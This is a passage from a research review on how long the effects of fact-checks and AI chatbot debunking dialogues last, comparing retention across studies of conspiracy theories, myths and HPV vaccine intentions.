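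Differences in delay explain part of the disagreement. Porter and Wood followed up after a little more than two weeks, while the COVID-19 researchers waited about five weeks in the United States and two months in Great Britain. The studies would be consistent if an effect fell to 40% at two weeks and below 24% at five weeks. But Chae and colleagues also waited only two weeks, and most of their effect had disappeared by then.

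A claim's subject is a poor guide to how long a fact-check lasts. Belief in the four pandemic myths returned, while the COVID-19 vaccine fact-checks kept an estimated 39% of their effect. Political fact-checks kept about half of their effect for a week during the 2020 election, but lost most of it within two weeks in Chae and colleagues' experiments. Durability seems to vary more between individual claims than between broad subjects. In the election study, one of six corrections kept almost all of its effect, and the results don't explain why.

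A large immediate effect is easier to detect later than a small one, even if both fade at the same rate. Porter and Wood's fact-checks moved belief by about 15% of the scale, so 40% retention leaves about 6%. In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, the immediate effect was 5% to 8% of the scale, so the same retention would leave 2% or 3%. Counting how many effects are "still significant" therefore favours corrections that were strong initially. But stronger corrections do not necessarily keep a larger share of their effect. The vaccine fact-checks moved belief by only about 3% of the scale compared with the control group, yet their estimated retention was almost the same as Porter and Wood's.

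People may also hear the false claim again between surveys. The COVID-19 researchers suggested that the large volume of news and misinformation might have overwhelmed their fact-checks. This is plausible for a pandemic that dominated the news, but they did not test it. Horvath and colleagues asked people how often they had already heard the NHS claim. People who had often heard it believed it more, but the fact-check worked about as well on them as on others. This result does not show what happens when people hear the claim again after a correction.

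Accurate news can also shrink the difference, if the control group learns from television that antibiotics do not cure COVID-19. Researchers can detect this by checking whether the corrected group's belief in the false claim rose or the control group's fell.

The choice of answer scale probably explains little. Retention is a ratio, so the units cancel out whether people answer on a four-point or a hundred-point scale. Porter and colleagues reanalysed their vaccine data with a method designed for ordered categories, and the estimates correlated with the originals at more than 0.99. The scale matters more when belief is already near the bottom of it. In Great Britain, so few people believed that Bill Gates's group had patented the virus that a fact-check could hardly reduce the number.

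Chance still explains much of the variation between these results. Horvath and colleagues' data are consistent with either zero or 40% retention, as is the estimate from the third survey in the 2020 election. The American COVID-19 result is harder to attribute to chance, because it rules out retention above about a quarter at five weeks. Taken together, the studies make it likely that a typical single fact-check loses about half its effect in a week and most of it within a month or so.

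These studies give much less information about whether fading differs between countries. Porter and Wood's 40% and the vaccine study's 39% are averages over several countries. The best direct comparison is between the United States and Great Britain. COVID-19 fact-checks faded in both, although the pandemic was a more partisan issue in the United States.

### Forgetting that the claim was false

The simplest explanation for fading is that people forget the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues give the example of a correction about mercury in vaccines, which explains that the toxic kind, methyl mercury, builds up in the body, while the kind in vaccines, ethyl mercury, leaves it quickly. On one view of memory, a reader stores the claim with a mental tag marking it as false. Weeks later, the words "mercury in vaccines" still sound familiar, but the reader may not recall the tag or the explanation.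 People tend to take familiarity as a sign of truth, so the claim seems plausible again.

Psychologists had already found that false information keeps affecting people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which they call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a story, learn that one detail was wrong, and then answer questions about what happened. A simple retraction usually only halves their references to the wrong detail. The effect can appear within minutes, so it differs from a correction fading over time, although memory failures may contribute to both.

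Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested the role of memory directly. They asked 612 Americans to rate 16 false statements and 16 true ones from 0 to 10. Two-thirds then read short corrections and confirmations, while the rest were a control group. Everyone rated the statements again immediately and a month later. Each time, the people who had read the corrections also tried to recall whether the researchers had told them each statement was true or false.

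For each person, the researchers calculated how far belief had returned to its starting point:

b = (d − i) ÷ (p − i)

Here p is belief before the correction, i is belief immediately afterwards and d is belief after the delay. Someone whose belief falls from 8 to 2 and then rises to 5 scores 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. A score of 1 means that belief has returned to its level before the correction. The index measures one person's change without a control group, so it is not simply the reverse of retention.

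After adjusting for unreliable answers, the researchers found that memory explained 66% of the differences between people in how much their beliefs returned. Some people who believed the misinformation remembered that it had been marked false, which the researchers called dissenting. Others had forgotten the correction and thought they had been told the misinformation was true. Dissenting stayed about as common over the month, while forgetting quadrupled. After a month, 57% of the people who believed the misinformation thought the researchers had presented it as true.

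The 66% figure may overstate the influence of memory. Participants answered the memory and belief questions on the same scale, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Someone who did not remember the correction might have based their memory answer on their own belief. The order of the two questions made no difference to average ratings, but this does not rule out such guessing.

Similarly, *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* cites earlier work in which belief in corrected myths returned more after longer delays and among older adults, which is consistent with differences in how well people recollect things. In two experiments with false headlines, *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that belief rose again over time after every kind of correction, but stayed below belief in uncorrected headlines. Corrections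 that labelled both the false detail and the true one kept belief lowest, perhaps because readers had something to remember in place of the false detail.

### Wanting to believe the claim

Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people return to a false belief because it suits their politics or identity. A voter might accept that a favourite politician got a figure wrong, then gradually find reasons to disregard the fact-check. If this were the main cause of fading, more people should disagree with the fact-check over time, and corrections should fade faster when the false claim favours a person's own side.

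The evidence for either prediction is weak. Dissenting did not increase in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiment. In the 2020 election study, fading was broadly similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for claims that flattered either party. The subgroup estimates show no sign of a large difference, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. COVID-19 fact-checks faded similarly in the United States and Great Britain, which also suggests that political conflict did not cause the fading.

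Even the immediate effects only partly fit the theory. COVID-19 fact-checks often reduced belief more among the people most likely to resist them, including Americans who approved of Trump and people with little trust in health institutions. These groups believed the myths more at the start, so their belief had more room to drop. Among Americans who disapproved of Trump, belief fell less in absolute terms but by a larger percentage.

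Some people reject corrections outright. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) about a fictional minibus accident, in which readers first learned that the passengers were elderly and later that they were not. More than 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it, and these people kept using the false detail about as often as people who had never received a correction. In the vaccine study, the most sceptical third of participants changed their beliefs least. People who had voted for Britain to leave the EU were unlikely to accept the fact-check about migrants from *The Guardian*, a left-leaning paper, but they accepted the same text from *The Daily Telegraph* or an independent organisation.

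All of these people resisted the correction from the start. Motivation may therefore have more influence on how far belief drops on the first day, while memory may have more influence on how much of it returns. This is tentative because no study here followed strongly committed partisans and measured their memory and belief separately.

### Reminders and repetition

If people lose corrections because they forget them, a reminder should help. Chae and colleagues tested this by sending some participants reminders to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate. The reminders did not repeat the full fact-check, but people who received them were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks.

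Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from one of the researchers' departments, interprets this as a problem of access, in which people may still have the correction in memory but not think of it when they see the claim again. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' result differs a little, since their participants often got the answer wrong even when asked directly what they had been told. Both could be right if a correction first becomes hard to recall and is later forgotten. A reminder in the first two weeks would then come before people forget the correction, but after a month they might not remember it even when asked directly.

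Reminders could also work by making people more suspicious in general. Both claims in the reminder experiment were misleading, so either general suspicion or a well-remembered correction could explain the results. Sending the same reminders to people who never saw a fact-check would help separate the two explanations.

Repeating the whole fact-check was less successful in the COVID-19 study. People who read the articles a second time showed the same immediate drop in belief as people reading them for the first time. The effect of the first reading had apparently gone by then, so the second may have worked like a first reading. Swire-Thompson and colleagues still recommend repeated corrections, and a shorter gap might produce a different result. Porter and colleagues likewise suspect that people in the vaccine study needed more fact-checking.

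*Sustaining exposure to fact checks* reports a field experiment in South Africa that tested a much larger intervention. Africa Check worked with researchers to send people fact-checks over WhatsApp once every two weeks for six months, which is more like following a fact-checking organisation than reading a single article in a survey. By the end, participants had received some fact-checks days earlier and others months earlier, so their overall improvement cannot be compared with 40% retention at two weeks. That comparison would require separate results for each fact-check according to when it arrived.

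### Retention by country and delay

The table gives retention only where the researchers reported it. The cells for the COVID-19 myths are blank because the limits of 24% and 35% given earlier were calculated from the published intervals.

| Claims tested | Country | Delay | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 election claims | United States | At least one week | 48.9% |
| 2020 election claims (six only) | United States | More than two weeks | 34.3%, not distinguishable from zero |
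| 17 claims on various subjects | Three of Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom | More than two weeks | 40% |
| COVID-19 vaccine claims | Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Mexico, United States | About two weeks | 39% (p = 0.06) |
| Claims about US politicians | United States | Two weeks | |
| EU migrants and the NHS | United Kingdom | 16 days on average | |
| 16 false statements, including mercury in vaccines | United States | One month | |
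| Four COVID-19 myths | United States | About five weeks | |
| Four COVID-19 myths | Great Britain | About two months | |
| COVID-19 posts corrected by other users | Brazil, India, United Kingdom | No follow-up | |

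## How long corrections by chatbots last

Most of a typical fact-check's effect seems to disappear within about a month. In the first large trial of debunking dialogues with a language model, belief had hardly returned toward its original level after two months. In a later trial with another model, researchers estimated that about half of the effect remained after five weeks. The two results are closer than they look. In both trials, researchers asked people again about the same conspiracy theory. In other follow-ups, they asked about different theories or tested people's skill at spotting fake news, so those results can't show how long the original correction lasted.

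### Two months after a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo

Costello and colleagues ran their first experiment in January 2024. They excluded people who described no conspiracy theory, rated theirs below 50 or received an inaccurate summary of it from GPT-4 Turbo, which left 774 American adults.

Sixty per cent of participants discussed their theory with the model, whose replies were often hundreds of words long, with headings and lists. The other 40% talked to the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Afterwards, all participants rated the one-sentence summary of their theory again.

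Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The debunking group's belief fell 21% from its starting level, compared with 1% for the control group. Just over a quarter of the debunking group ended up below 50, meaning they no longer leaned towards believing the theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. A second experiment a few weeks later found a smaller effect of 12.3 points, but the researchers did not question its participants again, so all the evidence on durability comes from the first experiment.

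Of the 774 people in the first group, 631 returned after ten days to rate the same sentence again, and 529 returned after two months. By two months, average belief had changed by 0.03 points since the end of the conversation, with a confidence interval from −2.24 to 2.31. A rebound of more than about 2.3 points, or a seventh of the immediate effect, is therefore unlikely among the people who returned.

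About a third of each group was missing at two months. In the debunking group, those who returned had started with much the same level of belief as those who did not, but the conversation could still have worked better on those who returned. To allow for that, the researchers assumed that the 14% who missed a follow-up had gone back to their original belief, and the estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

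The 14% is close to the dropout rate at ten days, and far more people were missing at two months. If all of them had returned to their original belief and everyone else had kept the full effect, about 11 of the 16.8 points, or 68%, would remain. That is well above the roughly 40% that remained two weeks after Porter and Wood's fact-checks.

That comparison is uneven because Costello and colleagues' participants named a theory they already believed and discussed it for over eight minutes. In the fact-check experiments, the researchers chose the claims, and many participants barely believed them to begin with. The absence of a rebound also doesn't show that 100% of the effect lasted, because belief in the control group may have fallen by then.

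### Effects on other theories and on behaviour

Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, including ones they had not discussed. Average belief in these theories fell by 3.05 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.64 in the control group. After two months, belief in the debunking group was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

The effect was larger for theories that people had believed beforehand. Belief in those fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's drop is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected theories that each person rated highly. The difference between the groups was 6.1 points at first and 5.3 after two months, so about 88% of the effect remained. But the later difference could be anywhere from 2.3 to 8.4 points, so the true share is uncertain.

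This is good evidence that the change lasted and extended beyond the theory under discussion. It doesn't show that people became better judges of evidence, because all 15 theories were false.

The immediate effect did not differ significantly between types of theory. It was 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 US election and 11.8 for theories about COVID-19. People who called their theory extremely important to their worldview changed less, by 5.8 points, and people who trusted AI and institutions changed more. The researchers did not report whether the correction lasted equally well in each of these groups.

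In the second experiment, people who had been through the debunking dialogue were more willing to ignore or unfollow accounts that promoted their theory. The researchers also tried to measure actual behaviour by asking people to sign a petition against the theory, but they discarded the results. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the petitions, and crowd workers judged only about half of them to oppose the theory at all. For example, a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens was asked to sign a call for more government transparency about aliens.

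### The correction of the data, and people who came by choice

These figures come from the original article, and some may have changed slightly because Costello and colleagues have since corrected their data. The first experiment now includes 748 people instead of 774, and the main analyses of both experiments include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The correction uses the original rules for deciding whose follow-up answers count, so it confirms that the reported durability holds after the screening errors are fixed, but it is not a new test of durability.

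In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who was not involved in the paper, said that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced its results in two experiments. The article does not mention whether they questioned participants again later, so the experiments may support only the immediate effect.

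The results also may not apply to people who aren't paid to take part. Costello and colleagues put their chatbot on a public website, debunkbot.com, which had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months. Most left without finishing a conversation. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from visitors who finished and agreed to share their answers. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. The most common pattern, at 9%, was a certainty rating of 100 both before and after.

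Without a control group, we can't know how many of the 17% became more certain because of the chatbot. Some visitors may have been joking, and others may have moved the slider carelessly. Nobody followed up with these people either. They were also an unusual audience for a debunking service, since 68% leaned towards the Democrats and more had a doctorate than had only finished high school.

Dollman tried the chatbot and found it too ready to argue on the believer's terms. Three-quarters of the way through the conversation, he asked for the strongest piece of evidence against the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. He found the answer more convincing than anything it had told him before. If other users have the same experience, a chatbot that opened with its best evidence might do better, but that would need testing.

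### Antisemitic conspiracy theories after five weeks

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar experiment run in January 2025 with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 1,224 American participants each believed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that families like the Rothschilds manipulate world events. These theories are centuries old and tied to prejudice, so one might expect belief in them to be harder to change with evidence than belief in a theory about the moon landings.

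One group discussed its conspiracy theory with the model, and another discussed the pros and cons of working from home. A third group also discussed working from home, then read a warning that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the working-from-home chat alone and by 9.3 points more than the chat followed by the warning, so the warning itself lowered belief by about 4 points at most.

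Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 people returned and rated the same summary of their belief. In the debunking group, average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 after the conversation and was now 70.3, so 80% of the original drop remained.

The researchers' own estimate of persistence is much lower, at 49%. They attribute most of the gap to the control group, whose belief had drifted down by the follow-up without any correction. If 49% of the 13.1-point effect remained, the control group's belief would have fallen five to six points from its starting level.

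The 49% is a persistence coefficient, however, not a direct comparison of the two groups. Inconsistent answers pull such coefficients towards a middling value, so 0.49 would be unsurprising even if the correction had lasted rather better.

A simpler test is more convincing. The researchers compared the groups' ratings at follow-up and found that the debunking group still believed its theories significantly less, so some of the effect clearly lasted. The share that lasted is probably below 80%, because the control group's ratings drifted down, but the data do not establish that it is half.

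Measured only by how much belief rebounded in the debunking group, GPT-4 Turbo's corrections in the first trial kept almost all of their effect for two months, and Claude's kept 80% for five weeks. Much of the contrast between "virtually undiminished" and "49%" therefore comes from the choice of statistic. The rest could be due to the model, the theories or chance.

Rabb and colleagues also asked how favourably people viewed Jews. The dialogue made no significant difference overall, but among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, it raised favourability by 7.3 points compared with the control group. The persistence coefficient for this change was 53%. When the researchers compared the groups directly at follow-up, they found no significant difference, but with so few people they could easily have missed one, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasted.

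### Theories about events still in the news

A model has much less evidence to draw on when a conspiracy theory is only a week old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports two experiments on such theories. One involved 472 people who suspected a conspiracy behind the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, and the other involved 1,042 people who suspected one behind the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants debated the theory with one of Google's Gemini models for at least five rounds, debated cats and dogs with it, or read 15 fact-checked points about the event.

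The debunking dialogue lowered belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points for Trump and 7.5 for Kirk, compared with the chat about pets. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. These effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories, but much larger than the effect of the list, which apparently lowered belief by only about one point.

The follow-ups, one to two months later, tested whether the effect had spilled over to beliefs about other events.

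Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who returned to the study, those who had had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would learn the truth about the second incident. They were also less likely to think the truth would be hidden from most people.

The Kirk follow-up showed no such effect. The researchers asked 872 returning believers about a shooting and arson attack at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan that took place two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. The debunking group's belief in a conspiracy behind that attack was 0.5 points lower than the control groups', with a confidence interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. The debunking group believed somewhat less in other popular conspiracy theories, but the difference was not significant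 after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

The researchers suggest that the church attack attracted fewer conspiracy beliefs, leaving less to reduce. Average belief in a plot was 48 out of 100, compared with 63 for Kirk and 65 for Trump. Similarity between the events may also matter, since arguments about one attempt on Trump's life apply readily to a second, while the Michigan attack had a different kind of target and raised different questions. The null result deserves somewhat more weight because the researchers registered their plan in advance for the Kirk follow-up but not for the Trump experiment.

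The persistence coefficients were 12% for the church attack and 19% for other conspiracy theories. Both are small. People who are prone to conspiracy theories tend to rate all of them higher, so ratings of one theory can help predict later ratings of another even if the dialogue had no lasting effect.

### What makes the conversations work

The best evidence on what makes the dialogue work comes from *Just the facts*, in which researchers changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. They told some participants that the AI was trying to change their minds and asked others to debate it. In other versions, the model kept its replies short or gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The dialogue reduced belief in all these versions. It failed only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

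An organisation uneasy about telling a chatbot to change people's minds could therefore tell it to inform them instead and still expect an effect.

Two other findings from the same experiment support this conclusion. Of the model's strategies, only reasoning statistically accounted for changes in belief, and participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's evidence. These findings are weaker support than the comparison between versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much reasoning each person received, and people don't always know what persuaded them. Rabb and colleagues' warning message provides stronger support. It told people that their belief was false and dangerous but gave no reasons, and it had less than a third of the full dialogue's effect.

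The two experiments on recent events complicate this account, because the model argued differently in each but the dialogues had almost the same effect. During the first, almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, and the model relied less on facts and reasoning than it had with older theories. It asked more questions, recommended credible sources more often and put more emphasis on how little was known. More was known about Kirk's killer during the second, and the model argued much as it had about older theories.

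A model with few facts can still give someone a good reason for doubt. For example, it can point out that unanswered questions about a gunman are not evidence of a plot. "Counterevidence" may therefore be too narrow a term for what makes corrections work, and "relevant reasons" may be more accurate.

The list of 15 facts had little effect despite containing plenty of evidence, presumably because it did not address each reader's own reasons for suspicion. Someone who thinks the Secret Service stood aside on purpose may learn nothing useful from a list that covers the gunman's age and the time of the shooting. But the list also differed from the dialogue in length, format and the effort it required, so the lack of tailoring is only one possible explanation.

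All of these results concern the immediate effect. Costello and colleagues think evidence also explains why the effect lasts. They cite a psychological theory that people who change their minds after thinking hard about arguments stay persuaded longer than people who respond to superficial cues. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that corrections fade when people forget them, since people may remember an answer to their own argument better than a general article.

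Nobody has tested the explanation directly. To do so, researchers could repeat the different versions of the dialogue, question everyone again two months later and check whether the versions with the most evidence kept the largest share of their effect. Conversations with GPT-4o about British politics lost most of their effect within a month, so the effects of talking to a chatbot do not always last.

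### Lasting belief and lasting skill

A correction can last for months without making people better at recognising new false claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested this skill in 67 people in the United States and Britain over four weeks.

Participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they first judged four pairs of headlines and images on their own, two real and two AI-generated. They then discussed the same four pairs with a chatbot that combined GPT-4o with web searches and tried to lead them to the right answer. Finally, they judged new pairs without help.

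People's accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot than it had been a few minutes earlier. Part of that gain came from the study's design. The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so participants received help only with items it had classified correctly. On unfiltered news, it would sometimes have led them to the wrong answer.

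People's accuracy without the chatbot, measured on new items at the end of each session, was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first. The researchers conclude that the chatbot may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

The evidence for damage is much weaker than the evidence that nobody learned. The study had no control group that completed the same sessions without a chatbot, so the decline could have other causes. Participants may have been tired by the end of a 40-minute session or bored by the third one, or the last set of items may have been harder. Each person saw only a few items per session, so a handful of difficult fakes could noticeably affect the results. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

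People's accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of what they retained, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had last used the chatbot two weeks earlier. This accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the fourth week than in the first, with a confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. If the chatbot had done lasting harm, accuracy at the start of sessions should have clearly fallen too. The larger decline at the end of sessions looks more like fatigue or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot.

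Almost all of that decline came from people accepting more of the fake items. They recognised real news about as well as before. If anything, they had become less suspicious, whereas the usual worry is that seeing many corrections makes people suspicious of everything.

The researchers also looked at which of the chatbot's behaviours were associated with better judgement. People whose conversations contained guiding questions had been more accurate before talking to it (a correlation of 0.46), and people who were given the answer straight away had been less accurate. The chatbot behaved differently depending on whether someone's first judgement was right, so people's accuracy may have shaped the conversation rather than the other way round. These correlations therefore don't show that guiding questions teach people better than direct answers do.

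The study could also have measured retention. In the second and third sessions, participants were shown two items from the session two weeks earlier. The researchers left these repeated items out of their analysis because they were interested in new ones.

These findings are compatible with the lasting effects on conspiracy beliefs, because spotting an unfamiliar fake is a different task from continuing to doubt a theory. The conspiracy trials offer some encouragement to services trying to dispel a particular rumour, but the MIT study provides no evidence that people learn to manage without the service.

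### Which models researchers have followed over time

The follow-ups cover five models, and only two of them have a delayed rating of the conspiracy theory that people had discussed.

| Subject of the conversation | Model | Later questions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory of the participant's choice | GPT-4 Turbo | The same theory and 15 well-known ones | 10 days and 2 months |
| An antisemitic conspiracy theory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same theory and attitudes to Jews | 35 to 44 days |
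| The first attempt on Trump's life | Gemini 1.5 Pro | The second attempt | 2 months |
| The killing of Charlie Kirk | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A church attack and other conspiracy theories | About 1 month |
| Real and AI-generated news images | GPT-4o | New images | 2 and 4 weeks |

All of these are old models by late 2026. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested several frontier models, including the more recent GPT-5.2, on nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They tested whether models are better at arguing against such theories than for them, which is a separate question from how long either effect lasts.

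The two-month result for GPT-4 Turbo may not apply to the model a correction service would use today. A newer model might find better evidence and produce a larger immediate effect. The effect remaining after two months would then probably be larger too, even if it faded at the same rate. It is unknown whether people would also keep a larger share of the initial effect.

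## Chatbots tested against written material in the same experiment

The effects of debunking dialogues seem to last longer than those of fact-checks in separate studies, but those studies involved different people and claims. To find out whether the chatbot itself makes the difference, researchers have to randomly assign similar people to a chatbot or a text and question both groups again later.

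Four trials have compared chatbots with written material, on psychology myths, vaccination, miscaptioned photographs and election rumours. None shows convincingly that one kind of correction fades faster than the other. The chatbot did better in the trial on psychology myths, and the text did better in the trials on vaccination and election rumours, though the differences were not always statistically significant. In all three, the one that did better on the first day was still ahead by a similar margin at the last follow-up. In the trial on photographs, the differences are too small to interpret with confidence.

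### Psychology myths

Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 adults who believed at least one of 16 myths about psychology. The most popular was that people learn best when teaching matches their learning style, which participants rated at 85 out of 100 on average. Each person worked on the myth they believed most strongly. A third discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds, a third read a passage about the subject, and a control group chatted with the same model about health care, firefighters or pets.

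Claude also wrote the passages, so the trial did not test human-written material. The dialogues and passages differed in format, tailoring and how directly they addressed the myth. The model in the dialogue knew each person's rating and their reasons for believing the myth, and it had instructions to challenge the belief with evidence, in a warm tone and with vivid examples. The passages addressed the myth only indirectly.

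The sample passage on whether classical music makes babies smarter opens by calling music a universal human experience. It reports that many studies failed to reproduce the "Mozart effect", but it spends most of its length on the benefits of music lessons for memory, language and friendship. Someone could finish it with a higher opinion of music than they started with. Corbett and Tangen note in their own review of earlier research that texts which state a myth and then refute it often work better than ordinary explanations. The dialogue was therefore compared with a fairly weak kind of text.

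Even so, both corrections had large effects. These are the differences in belief between the groups, in points out of 100, after adjustment for people's starting beliefs:

| Comparison | Right after | 10 days | 2 months | Share retained at 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue against unrelated chat | 36.6 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 55% |
| Text against unrelated chat | 26.8 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 44% |
| Dialogue against text | 9.8 | 12.2 | 8.1 | |

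The first column of results includes all 375 people, while the later columns include only the 310 or so who answered every survey. The change of sample makes little difference. In the smaller group, retention is 58% for the dialogue and 47% for the text, measured by how far each group moved from its own starting point relative to the control group.

The dialogue seems to have kept a larger share of its effect than the text did, but the estimates are imprecise. Based on the published confidence intervals for the two-month effects, and ignoring the error in the immediate effects, the dialogue could have kept 28% to 81% of its effect and the text 9% to 80%.

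About two-thirds of the apparent fading of each correction's effect came from a decline in the control group's belief, and only a third from corrected people returning to the myth. Among people who answered every survey, the control group's belief fell by 10 points between the end of the first session and the two-month follow-up, while belief rose by 4.8 points in the dialogue group and 4.3 in the text group.

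Regression to the mean probably explains some of that decline, because the researchers picked each person's highest rating out of 16, which is likely to be unusually high for them. Some people in the control group may also have looked up the myths out of curiosity. Dropout could have contributed too, because 20% of the control group was missing at two months, compared with 11% of the dialogue group and 8% of the text group.

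Corbett and Tangen conclude that the dialogue's advantage had diminished by two months. The gap went from 9.8 points at first to 8.1 at the end, so the advantage mainly lost its statistical significance, not its size. They also report a highly significant difference in how the groups changed over time. But that test included the control group, whose belief fell while belief in the other two groups rose slightly, so it doesn't show that the gap between the dialogue and text groups was narrowing.

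The researchers suggest that the conversation may have made the facts feel clear and easy to accept, and that this sort of persuasion wears off. They point out that belief recovered more in the dialogue group, but it recovered only half a point more than in the text group, so there is very little difference to explain.

Neither correction reduced belief in the other 15 myths. People found the dialogue more engaging than the text (85 versus 75 out of 100), and those who had the dialogue felt more confident that they understood the topic (76 versus 63). But the control group, which talked about subjects like pets and firefighters, was the most confident, at 80. Confidence ratings like these are a poor guide to how much people have learned from a correction.

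### Vaccination

A trial by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV*, compared a chatbot with a stronger alternative, public health materials. It involved 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children were eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. The children were unvaccinated, or their parents didn't know whether they had received the vaccine.

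One group received no message. Another read roughly 600 words from their country's public health agency. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination. One version replied in its usual style, with long answers and bullet points, and the other had to sound conversational and keep every reply under three sentences. The last three groups had to read or chat for at least three minutes. The main question was how likely parents were, from 0 to 100, to vaccinate their child within a year.

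This trial changed the author, source label, format and tailoring all at once, so it can't show which of them matters, but it comes closest to the decision a health service would face. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, defended the choice of comparison in an article by Scheffler, *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*: "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test."

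Right after the session, all three treatments raised parents' intention to vaccinate compared with no message. The effect was d = 0.53 for the agency text, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. At 45 days, only the agency text still had a detectable effect.

An earlier version of the article, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), gives the follow-up results in points for 930 parents who passed attention checks and gave consistent answers about which child they meant. The text initially raised their vaccine intentions by about 12 points. The increase was 7.1 points after 15 days and 7.4 points after 45 days, or roughly 60% of the initial effect.

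The evidence on how long the effects lasted differs between the two chatbots. The conversational one was 5.2 points behind the text at first and 5.6 points behind at 45 days, and both gaps were statistically significant. This implies that about 2 of its original 7 points remained. It and the text each lost about 5 points, but the text had started from a higher level.

The default chatbot began about two points behind the text, a gap that could easily be chance. At 45 days its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, but Sehgal and colleagues don't report that it was significantly worse than the text. The 671 parents remaining across the four groups were enough to reliably detect only a gap of about seven points or more, which is nearly as large as the text's remaining effect. The researchers would probably have missed an effect from the default chatbot that was half as large as the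 text's.

Scheffler reports that parents who read the text had higher intentions at 45 days than those who used the chatbots. That may be true of the averages, but the preprint gives statistical support only for the difference from the conversational chatbot. These distinctions are fragile. At 15 days, the preprint found no detectable effect from either chatbot, but ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a summary of the published article, reports one for the conversational chatbot, which initially had the weaker effect of the two.

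In this trial, unlike most others, the researchers measured parents' intentions about two weeks before the session, so parents were less likely to remember their first answer and adjust the second to please the researchers. The psychology trial collected both ratings in the same session.

A bigger limitation is that intending to vaccinate a child is different from believing a true or false claim. A parent could accept that the vaccine is safe and still not want it yet. None of the treatments increased parents' reports that their child had been vaccinated, their donations to an immunisation charity or their clicks on a link for booking an appointment. The vaccination result is weak evidence because few parents may have had a chance to get their child vaccinated within 45 days, but parents could donate or click on the spot.

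### Why another vaccine trial favoured the chatbot

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Dialogues with AI Effectively Address Parents' Concerns about HPV Vaccination*, reached a more optimistic conclusion in a test of GPT-4 Turbo with American parents. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate sons by 4 points more than a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did, and their intention to vaccinate daughters by 3.5 points more.

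The most obvious difference between the chatbots and the written material is how long parents spent with them. Xu and colleagues required parents to spend only one minute with the brochure, but parents spent an average of 12 minutes with the chatbot. Spending more time on the subject may well change parents' minds more, whatever the format. In the three-country trial, parents spent about five minutes with the default chatbot, roughly 70 seconds longer than with the text, which 98% of the text group said they had read carefully.

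Chance probably isn't the whole explanation. Based on the preprint's figures, the default chatbot's immediate effect could plausibly have been from about 6 points smaller than the text's to 2 points larger, a range that excludes a 4-point advantage.

The longer conversations may also have been better. In the three-minute version, parents typed only 67 words on average. The chatbot had each parent's main reason for hesitating, but little chance to find a second reason or try another argument. Sehgal and colleagues chose three minutes because they thought it realistic for public health work, but acknowledged that parents who came across a chatbot themselves might talk longer.

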